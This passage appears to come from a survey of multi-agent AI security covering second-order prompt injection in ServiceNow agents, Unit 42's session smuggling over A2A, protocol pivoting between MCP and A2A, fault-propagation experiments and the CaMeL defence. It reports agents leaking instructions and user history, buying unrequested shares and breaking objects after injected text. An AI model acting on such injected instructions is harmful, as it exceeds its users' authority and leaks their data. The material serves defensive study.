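Both agents were working for the same administrator, so TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is not quite accurate in describing low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The second agent added the tools for changing records. Limiting the second agent to a subset of the first agent's permissions would not have removed the administrator's right to read the restricted ticket, unless somebody had also limited that right to the ticket being categorised.

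David C cites a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. That rule would have worked better here. After reading the description, the agent would have had only the ticket author's rights, which didn't include opening the restricted ticket. The agent might also have been unable to categorise the new ticket, since a user who can create tickets can't necessarily change their category.

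AppOmni recommends requiring a user's approval for tools that change records or send email, and splitting agents into teams that each have only what one task needs. The ticket agent would then be unable to reach the record agent. Costello acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse whatever the remaining agents can do.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello didn't dispute this, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI". Each setting is defensible by itself, since an administrator's agent needs the administrator's rights for some jobs, and agents that can find help finish more tasks. But a warning in the documentation protects only the customers who read it and change their settings.

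AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, because on 19 November 2025 it launched AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents and blocks prompt injection. That interest doesn't cast much doubt on the finding, since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, but AppOmni's write-up includes no test of how well AgentGuard catches such attacks.

### A hired specialist that keeps asking questions

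One customer controlled all the agents in Costello's test, and none was malicious. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack in which the hired agent is malicious and belongs to someone else. Unit 42 calls the attack agent session smuggling.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets an agent find agents run by other organisations and send them tasks. The agent that sends the request is the client, and the one that does the work is the remote agent. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, points out that a remote agent's internal state is hidden by design, so the client can't verify what that agent does with the data it receives.

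In Unit 42's demonstrations, the client is a financial assistant with access to a user's investments, and the remote agent is a research assistant under the attacker's control. The user asks for their portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news, which the financial assistant delegates to the research assistant. Before delivering the briefing, the research assistant asks what look like clarifying questions. The financial assistant answers them, disclosing its own instructions, a description of its tools and the user's earlier conversation.

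The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the finished briefing, all from this side exchange. The researchers could see these entries because they were using a developer's interface. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the briefing.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant added further "processing requirements" to the news request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. The research assistant had no access to the user's account. Only the financial assistant had the authority to trade, and it treated the research assistant's requests as part of its task.

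### Why it matters that the conversation keeps its state

A protocol is stateful if the parties can refer back to what they have already exchanged. In a continuing session, a malicious agent can start with an innocent question, use the answer to choose the next one, and try a different request if one fails. An attacker who plants text in a document has to guess in advance what will work on the agent that reads it. Unit 42 cites earlier research which found that models are much harder to defend against attacks spread over several turns.

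The financial assistant had just retrieved the user's portfolio when it contacted the research assistant, so the portfolio was in its context and the research assistant could uncover it by asking questions. A client could instead send the news request through a subagent with a fresh context and no trading tool. The remote agent could then uncover much less, and the subagent couldn't buy shares. Unit 42 didn't test this arrangement, and it would make the service less useful when the remote agent has a good reason to ask, such as needing to know which companies the user has invested in.

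Unit 42 stresses that it found no flaw in A2A and that the attack could affect any stateful protocol. It contrasts A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP servers, which provide those tools, generally handle each call separately and don't run on AI models, so Unit 42 considers them less able to adapt an attack as they go.

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet company Akamai, previews a version of MCP due in July 2026 that makes the protocol stateless. It lists the hijacking of protocol sessions and unsolicited prompts from servers among the risks the new version removes, so earlier versions had both. But the new version also supports long-running tasks and leaves applications to manage their own state, so a malicious server could probably still spread an attack over several exchanges if the application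 stores them.

### How likely session smuggling is, and what would stop it

Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. It described two successful demonstrations but gave no success rates, so we don't know how often a financial assistant would refuse. The trading demonstration also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had.

The researchers nevertheless call the risk realistic, because the attacker only has to get a victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. That would be difficult at a company where staff approve every outside agent, but much easier at one where agents choose their own contractors.

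According to Unit 42, the most effective defence is to have a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. This would have given the user a chance to refuse the share purchase. It wouldn't have stopped the leak unless the system also treated answering a contractor's question as a sensitive action, and users would soon tire of approving every answer.

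Unit 42 also suggests comparing each of the remote agent's requests with the user's original one and ending the session if they diverge. If the user asked for news, a request to buy shares clearly diverges. Questions about the user's holdings are harder to judge, because a legitimate research agent might ask them too.

Remote agents could also sign their AgentCards, the descriptions they publish of who they are and what they can do. A signature makes a reputable agent hard to impersonate, but as Unit 42 notes, it doesn't stop someone from subverting a trusted one. None of these defences comes with test results.

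### Requests that move from one protocol to another

A company may use A2A between its agents and MCP between each agent and its tools. In October 2026, news outlets reported on attacks that independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated on systems connected this way. He calls the technique protocol pivoting.

Suppose the accounts department's document-reading agent has no access to the supplier database but can send requests over A2A to a database agent, which reaches the database through MCP. A hidden line in an invoice leads the document-reading agent to request a lookup. The database agent treats this as a request from another of the company's agents and runs it with its own credentials. A filter on incoming documents and an access check on the database tool would each cover only part of this route. The filter might miss the hidden line, and the access check would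 pass because the database agent is allowed to use the tool.

Mohiuddin set out the general idea in June 2026 in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF under the surname Syed. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) quotes the draft's main claim, that defences designed for each protocol separately "do not address movement that crosses protocol boundaries". The draft was informational, so it wasn't meant to become a standard, and it expired on 3 December 2026. It also describes a tool for detecting some of the underlying flaws in MCP servers. Mohiuddin had tried the tool only on specially built test systems and made no claim about servers in use.

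The organisations in the press reports include Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. The reports give technical details for just two products:

| | Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases | Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-14540 | CVE-2026-97228 |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
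| Flaw | Follows redirects to addresses it should not contact | Lets an attacker insert data into a database-style query |
| Fix | Version 1.5.0 | September 2026 |

Google's MCP Toolbox connects agents to databases and other data sources. *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (CVE Program, 2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that the toolbox cleaned up its input but didn't check where redirects led. The toolbox's authority came from its position inside a company's network, so an attacker could use a redirect to make it contact internal services that outsiders normally can't reach. This long-established type of flaw is called server-side request forgery.

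Google itself gave the flaw its score of 8.0. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), repeats that score without an independent assessment. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the toolbox to permitted ranges of addresses and blocking unsafe ones. The catalogue entry credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw on 31 July 2026.

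Rapid7's free server gives AI assistants access to a customer's security data in bulk. It needs an access key generated by a platform administrator, according to its listing on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Any agent that can call the server therefore gets access through a key that someone with far more authority created. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026), Alexander Antipov's article on a Russian security news site, describes a flaw in the server and reports its low severity score. The score suggests that the flaw gave an attacker little use of that authority.

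### Whether the second agent adds anything

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection rather than a new kind of attack, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* on the Russian technology site iXBT.

The Google flaw supports Vervier more than Mohiuddin. Its catalogue entry doesn't mention communication between agents. It describes an attacker, or a malicious prompt, supplying crafted input, and the severity score is for an attack that requires no special privileges. One agent would be enough to deliver the input, and an attacker who could contact the toolbox directly wouldn't need an agent. The 8.0 therefore measures the danger of an unchecked redirect, not of protocol pivoting. Rapid7's 2.7 doesn't measure protocol pivoting either.

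A second agent matters when the first can't reach the target directly. Costello's ticket agent needed another agent to change records, and the document reader in the accounts department needs one to query the database. Protecting only the agents with powerful tools from outside text would leave this route open, because the text can still reach them through another agent.

According to iXBT, the recipient may also carry out an instruction from an internal agent that it would have rejected from an outsider. If so, an attack through two agents would be more effective than the same attack on one. An easy test would be to send a recipient the same instruction both ways and compare how often it obeys, but the reports on Mohiuddin's work give no such figures. The closest evidence is from Mallick and colleagues' tests with a malicious file reader, but they didn't compare its reports with the same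 text arriving directly from outside.

Even if every case starts with prompt injection, a company needs to know more than that to decide where to put its defences. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked the coding agents of three vendors, told Help Net Security for *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that injection was "just the delivery mechanism". Meged locates the vulnerabilities in the surrounding software, which approved each step separately without checking their combined effect.

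Misplaced trust between components can also cause harm without prompt injection. At a security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). The software carried out forged tool requests without checking that a model had written them. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so training it to resist malicious text would not have stopped them.

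Some of these flaws had demanding requirements. The attack on AWS needed a logged-in user, and the one on Vercel's software needed hostile code already running in the agent's restricted workspace. All three vendors issued fixes. AWS's managed service now rejects tool requests that come from the caller. Because this check is based on where a request comes from, it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. A similar shortcut was still present in Strands, AWS's open-source agent software, on 5 August. An attacker can use it only if the developer's application lets untrusted users submit structured messages or alter the stored conversation.

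## The same fault in teams with different structures

An orchestrator can spread the contamination by copying the attacker's extra payment into its brief to the payments agent, or stop it by comparing the request with the purchase order and dropping the payment. Watching a single team can't show whether a central orchestrator makes things better or worse, so several research groups have given the same tasks, and sometimes the same faults, to teams with different structures.

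### Five structures on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in Minecraft. They compared five structures:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their results.
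- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work over several rounds and combines what the other agents send back.
- In a decentralized team, every agent can message every other, and they debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

Most teams had three agents, plus the orchestrator if there was one. Every structure had the same prompts, tools and overall budget, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The agents made all the errors themselves, and none were planted.

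The table shows the averages. Dividing each structure's failure rate by the single agent's gives the third column.

| Structure | Success rate | Failures relative to single agent | Published error amplification | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
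| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

On average, teams with an orchestrator were about as successful as one agent working alone, but took almost four times as many turns. The effect varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, where each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. Orchestrators there split three-step jobs into research, stock-taking and crafting, though only the crafting was necessary.

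### What "17.2 times" measures

Error amplification is the column that other people quote. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a public summary of the work, describes it as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. The summary reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator held this to 4.4 times by acting as a "validation bottleneck". If that were right, adding an orchestrator would prevent about three quarters of the damage.

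The success rates rule this out. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed at every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The paper's first version nevertheless defined error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. In a 2026 revision, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. The 17.2 and 4.4 are now "trace-level" figures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs to represent the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The task-level ratio, which compares errors, is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

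Even with the new definition, the 17.2 figure is hard to interpret. Independent agents don't coordinate, and the same paper reports their coordination failure rate as 0%. They also needed only 58% more turns than a single agent, the smallest increase of any team.

The amplification figures don't predict success well either. Decentralized teams had a higher figure than centralized ones (7.8 against 4.4) but did slightly better. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 combinations, amplification had no detectable effect of its own on performance. In the first version, errors did more harm on tasks that involve many tools, but this interaction disappeared when the researchers added two benchmarks. The model was unlikely to settle whether amplification matters, because it uses one fixed figure per structure for every benchmark, which makes amplification hard to separate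 from the structures' other differences.

The paper's counts of factual errors are better evidence for the orchestrator. The three structures in which agents check each other's work averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Orchestrators helped most with context omissions, in which an agent overlooks something the team has already established. The rate was 8.3% in centralized teams, 11.2% in decentralized ones and 24.1% among independent agents. Decentralized teams, whose agents debate without an orchestrator, therefore got much of the same advantage over agents that don't communicate.

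The disadvantage of independent agents may also depend on the model. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on the web research tasks. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did worse than a single agent (35% against 45%), but they did slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%).

### Two experiments with planted faults

Kim and colleagues compared teams that each made their own mistakes. To test how structure affects a given fault, researchers have to put the same fault into each team. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) is an early example. It used two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, to introduce mistakes into an agent's responses, and covered six agent systems and four kinds of task. It compared a chain (A → B → C), a flat group in which neighbours talk back and forth (A ↔ B ↔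 C) and a hierarchy in which A directs B and C, which also talk to each other. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures.

The hierarchy combines a manager with two agents that can correct each other, so the result doesn't show how much the manager contributed. The models are also several generations old, but the two remedies the researchers tried are still of interest. A Challenger mechanism lets every agent dispute what the others send it, and an Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. In the best case, these recovered 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

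Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got the opposite ranking with newer models. They dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with outdated ones. Across 100 tasks and three models, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

That gap comes mostly from the flat team's second route for evidence, not from having a supervisor. In the chain, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchy, the worker sends it to a supervisor. The flat team is the same chain with a second route, which copies the evidence before the fault occurs and sends it straight to the deciding agent. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred at the handoff that this route bypasses. When Zhou and colleagues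 lost messages at that handoff, the flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. At earlier handoffs, where the second route had nothing to carry yet, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

The experiment is therefore really a test of backup copies, and a supervisor could receive one too. The 3% rates also overstate how often the teams answered incorrectly, because on some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if the required evidence was missing.

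A backup copy didn't always help. On software engineering tasks, when the worker's message never arrived, the flat team succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. When the message arrived with some content missing, the team failed every time, even though the intact copy was still available. An incomplete message can look finished, which makes the problem harder to notice than a missing message. Across all the structures, 76.2% of the failures from incomplete messages gave no immediate warning, while messages lost at this last handoff always did.

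Teams without a backup copy could sometimes recover by looking again. In 110 runs of chains and hierarchies on administrative web tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped an observation on its way back from the browser. The team later retrieved another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Teams could no longer look again once browsing was over and the worker was handing on its findings.

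Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such conflicting rankings. In their model of how errors spread, the damage depends on which agents communicate with each other, where the error enters and which agent's output becomes the final answer. In the 2024 experiment, the faults were in an agent's responses, while Zhou and colleagues put most of theirs in one particular message, so a structure that limits the damage in one case can do badly in the other.

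### One model call for several robots

An orchestrator normally receives a report from each specialist, which at least leaves a record that software can check. In some more centralized systems, one model reads every agent's observations together and chooses all their actions. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked one such system, which controls robots in a simulated kitchen.

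The robots, Alice and Bob, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. At each step, GPT-4o-mini received both robots' observations in a single call and returned an action for each. The researchers added text to one robot's observations, as if its camera had captured a notice in the room. The notice gave a false safety reason for breaking two objects.

When the text was in Alice's observations, Bob joined the attack in all five runs, although Bob's own observations were clean. When the text was in Bob's observations, Alice stayed on task in all five runs. With so few runs, the true rate of joining the attack could plausibly be as low as 48% for Bob and as high as 52% for Alice. The difference between the two directions is harder to attribute to chance, because a split that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if direction made no difference.

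Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the prompt, in which Alice's observations come first. They write that the model chose Alice's action before it encountered the text in Bob's observations. But a language model receives the whole prompt before it produces any output, so the text was available for both decisions. The order could still matter for another reason, for instance if the model tended to give extra work to whichever robot came later. In a test with three robots, text in the first one's observations affected each of the other two in three of five runs, and text in the last one's affected neither.

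When Alice's observations contained the text, Alice performed an average of 0.6 harmful actions per run and Bob performed 2.0. In three of the five runs, the robots put all the food away but also broke both objects. Checking whether the task was finished would not have revealed the damage, and an operator looking for a misbehaving robot would have suspected Bob, whose inputs were clean.

Nagaraja and colleagues separated the contexts by giving each robot its own model call with only its own observations. This reduced the attack's success but didn't eliminate it. The robots still shared a memory, a list of subtasks and a component for checking progress, so text could have travelled through those. Each of these would need its own boundary check.

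The experiment tested one older model in one kitchen, and the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, which probably made the attack easier. The underlying problem is more general, because nothing technical stops text about one agent from affecting the decision about another when a single model call handles both.

### Mistakes that start at the hub

Separate contexts don't protect specialists from the orchestrator's mistakes, because they all depend on its briefs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes failed runs from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assigns work to a group of agents. In 20% of these failures, the manager had given the group the wrong task. Checking each other's work would not have helped the agents if they all checked it against that assignment.

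The same study gives reason to doubt that an orchestrator will compare the reports it receives. Only 7% of failures in Magentic-One, the AutoGen orchestrator with a task ledger, began with an agent making something up. But 90% of its failed runs contained evidence against the error, and the team never used it. More than half ended with a fallback answer that the surrounding software produced.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a hub can speed up an error's spread. The researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the share rose one step at a time. It rose fastest in densely connected teams and those with a hub, and more slowly in decentralized ones. In their model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error it receives from several others. If each mention has an independent 30% chance of leading an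 orchestrator to adopt the error, the chance is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% when three specialists repeat it. The orchestrator can then pass the error to everyone else in its next briefs.

How far a change spreads through a team with a hub depends on what the model at the hub does with its inputs. In *ValueFlow* (2026), researchers altered the values that one agent expressed and measured how far the change spread. A simple formula based on the connections between agents predicted the spread moderately well for chains and for teams in which most agents talk to each other (correlations of 0.52 and 0.67). For star-shaped teams, which have a hub, the correlation was −0.23, so a diagram of such a team is a poor guide to how well it contains a change.

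The strongest model may not belong at the centre of a team. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research, and in all three model families a weak orchestrator with strong specialists did better than the reverse. With Claude models, for example, the scores were 42% and 37%. The differences were only 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, so none is convincing on its own. They are consistent with Wang and Mannby's finding that a strong model is easier to mislead when a weaker one does its reading, though Kim and colleagues' teams weren't under attack.

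### The cost of checking

A hub does make defences easier to add, because there are fewer connections to check. A hub with ten specialists has ten connections, whereas ten agents that all talk to each other have 45.

Stronger controls and monitoring of this kind reduce harmful behaviour but also make the agents collaborate less efficiently and complete fewer tasks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this loss the multi-agent security tax, a name taken from *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a 2025 conference paper by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues.

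How much a defence reduces task completion depends on what it blocks. ControlValve more than halved task completion on GPT-5.6 Terra, while Xu and colleagues' check of each action against the user's request lowered it by only 1.6 percentage points. That check lets agents exchange anything and applies only when one is about to act.

Security checks also add to the ordinary overhead of coordination. In Kim and colleagues' study, single agents achieved 67.7 successes per unit of tokens, and centralized teams achieved 21.5. If one agent can do a task alone, keeping the task undivided may be the most efficient way to prevent contamination between agents.

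### When a hub contains more than it spreads

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the choice. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability *p*, and the job fails if any wrong part reaches the final output. Without a hub:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This can't exceed *n* times *p*, so three independent agents can amplify failures at most threefold, which again shows that 17.2 must measure something else. If a hub catches a share *d* of the wrong parts, *p* shrinks to *p*(1 − *d*):

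P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

In this version the hub can only help, because it never makes a mistake itself. Suppose it also ruins a share *h* of jobs, for instance by assigning the wrong task. The team then succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. For three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Wrong parts the hub catches | Jobs that fail if the hub makes no mistakes | Share of jobs the hub can ruin before it does more harm than good |
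|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 24.9% |

An orchestrator that only merges reports is near the top of the table, where even an occasional bad brief outweighs its benefits. To move further down, it needs something to compare the reports with, such as a purchase order or a company's filing. It can also compare reports from two specialists that read the same document separately.

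In the model, agents make mistakes independently, which favours the hub. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, and that agents also reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. If three specialists running on the same model all misread a blurred figure in the same way, their matching answers give the hub no sign of the error. Using different models, or a fixed program for one of the readings, would make agreement stronger evidence that the reading is correct.

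With an attacker, *d* is no longer stable, because the attacker can look for the kind of false report that the orchestrator believes. An orchestrator that catches 90% of ordinary misreadings may catch almost none of these. Restrictions that don't depend on its judgement, such as a payment limit taken from the purchase order, matter more here. Peer-to-peer teams need them too, but in a hub team they protect against the failure of the one agent that can call all the others.

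The case for a hub is therefore strongest when the work divides into independent parts, the hub has a trusted source to check against, and software limits what its briefs can authorize. When each step depends on the last, one agent with the whole history will often do better. When the main danger is losing or damaging a piece of evidence, sending it to the deciding agent by a second route helps more than adding a supervisor, provided the agent can tell which copy is intact.

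## An orchestrator that never reads untrusted text

An ordinary orchestrator reads what its specialists send back and decides which agent acts next, so a false report can change the decision. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduces CaMeL, a system that separates reading from deciding. A planning model writes the whole plan as a program, using only the user's request, and never receives what the steps return. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies rules before each action.

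Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL as a single agent, but its two models divide the work much as an orchestrator and a specialist do. The main difference is that the specialist returns its output to the software, not to the orchestrator.

### The two-model proposal

CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. His *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes a privileged model that takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads emails and web pages but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

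To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it and store it as VAR1. It then asks for a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, having referred to both texts only by name and read neither. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only when it is a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can first confirm that the answer is on the list.

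Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found that an attacker's text can lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong email address, which the privileged model then uses without seeing it. CaMeL's rules and its record of where values came from are meant to guard against this.

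### Sending a document to an address in the notes

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the paper's main example. A user asks the system to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address. From this request, the planning model writes a five-step program. Suppose an attacker has managed to add a line to the notes:

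| Step | Who carries it out | What the attacker's line can change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Software | Nothing |
| Extract the document's name | Second model | The name |
| Extract Bob's address | Second model | The address |
| Fetch the document | Software | Which document, through the name |
| Send it to the address | Software, after checking the rules | The document and the recipient, if the rules allow it |

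In an ordinary agent, the line could also get the model to delete files or forward the user's inbox. Here, the program has no step for either, and the planning model finished writing it before the notes were opened.

The false address is still a danger, so the software attaches a tag to every value. The tag records the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted even though it looks like any other address. A rule might let the system send email without asking the user only if the recipient is already on the user's list of trusted contacts. If the attacker's address weren't on the list, the software would stop and ask.

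This rule doesn't check whether the address is Bob's. If the attacker's line gives the address of another trusted contact, the document goes to the wrong person without a warning. A stricter rule could compare the address with Bob's entry in the company directory.

In the accounts department, CaMeL would stop the hidden line in the invoice from adding a second payment, but it wouldn't catch the misread amount unless a rule checked that amount against the purchase order.

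### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that outside text can affect which of the program's branches runs but can't add a new one. ControlValve's graph of permitted calls is also meant to provide this. The second is that the software checks every tool call against the rules. Neither part ensures that the extracted values are correct or that a summary shown to the user is true.

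The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If an attacker tricks the user into pasting hostile text into it, the planning model reads that text as an instruction.
- The tool descriptions that the planning model reads are trustworthy too.
- The tags correctly identify untrusted sources, and the rules forbid the harmful actions.
- The software notices whenever one value depends on another.

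The last assumption doesn't always hold. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL can miss a dependence when a program skips a line. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public tag, because the line that would have changed both never ran. Anyone who can see the variable can work out that the balance is high. An attacker can't easily exploit this through injected text, since the planning model never reads that text, but the planning model could write such a program by accident.

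Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a language for agents, and used the proof checker Lean to verify that the language's tags track such dependencies. CaMeL has no comparable proof.

### When one CaMeL agent briefs another

Running CaMeL in every agent doesn't make the whole team secure. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration, the agents all ran CaMeL but still emailed job applicants' data to an outsider, because the orchestrator's program copied the injected instruction into a brief that the next agent's planning model read.

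Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general, assuming that a user can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass the result to another agent. In any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, some request will then let outside text influence an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each brief into an instruction, such as "send the supplied content to the supplied recipient", and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and its program uses the values when it runs. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they are passed on.

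On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents came through a brief. Multi-CaMeL currently works only for hierarchies where each agent has one parent. Teams that use shared memory or let agents message each other freely would need a different version.

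### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

In the CaMeL paper's main result on AgentDojo, the system completed 77% of tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the blogger jerry940917 (2026) in *Day 3｜CaMeL的已知代價*. Other results are less favourable. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) list figures for GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with two models.

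| Test | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, main result | 84% | 77% | – |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* rerun | – | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking tasks, rules off | – | 66.7% and 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| Banking tasks, rules on | – | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they copied the 53.6% from the published ones. The blogger mistakes it for an independent rerun that contradicts the 77%, but the gap may just reflect different models.

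Without a defence, 57.7% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. The attacks also disrupted the user's own tasks, and the undefended agent completed 50.0% of them, against 54.5% for CaMeL. So CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent only when there were no attacks.

CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to jerry940917. Willison points out that the second model can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model, since extracting a value is easier than writing a program. The second model could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents away from the planning model's provider.

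In the banking tests, much of the protection came from the fixed program. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a sensible program for the task would never contain. In the other 47, the program's own steps could be enough for the attack to succeed. Even with the rules off, nearly all attacks in both groups failed. Turning the rules on stopped the five that had succeeded but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half.

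That looks like a poor trade, but the benchmark probably understates the value of the rules. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to change an address or an amount instead of demanding a new action. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise AgentDojo's attacks as too weak. They had a second model remove suspicious instructions from tool results, and this simple filter also reduced successful attacks to zero, while the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of security against a determined attacker. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its fixed program doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

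The loss seems to be smaller with better models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. These tests had no rules switched on, so they measure only the loss from planning in advance.

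### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well, and admits he has had trouble with similar permission systems even after years of working in security.

Later designs move some of this work to tool developers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes tool servers that supply tags and rules along with their results. GitHub's server, for example, can mark text from a public repository as untrusted and text from a private one as private. This saves users work, but mistakes in the tags can go unnoticed. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats a source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to tag it.

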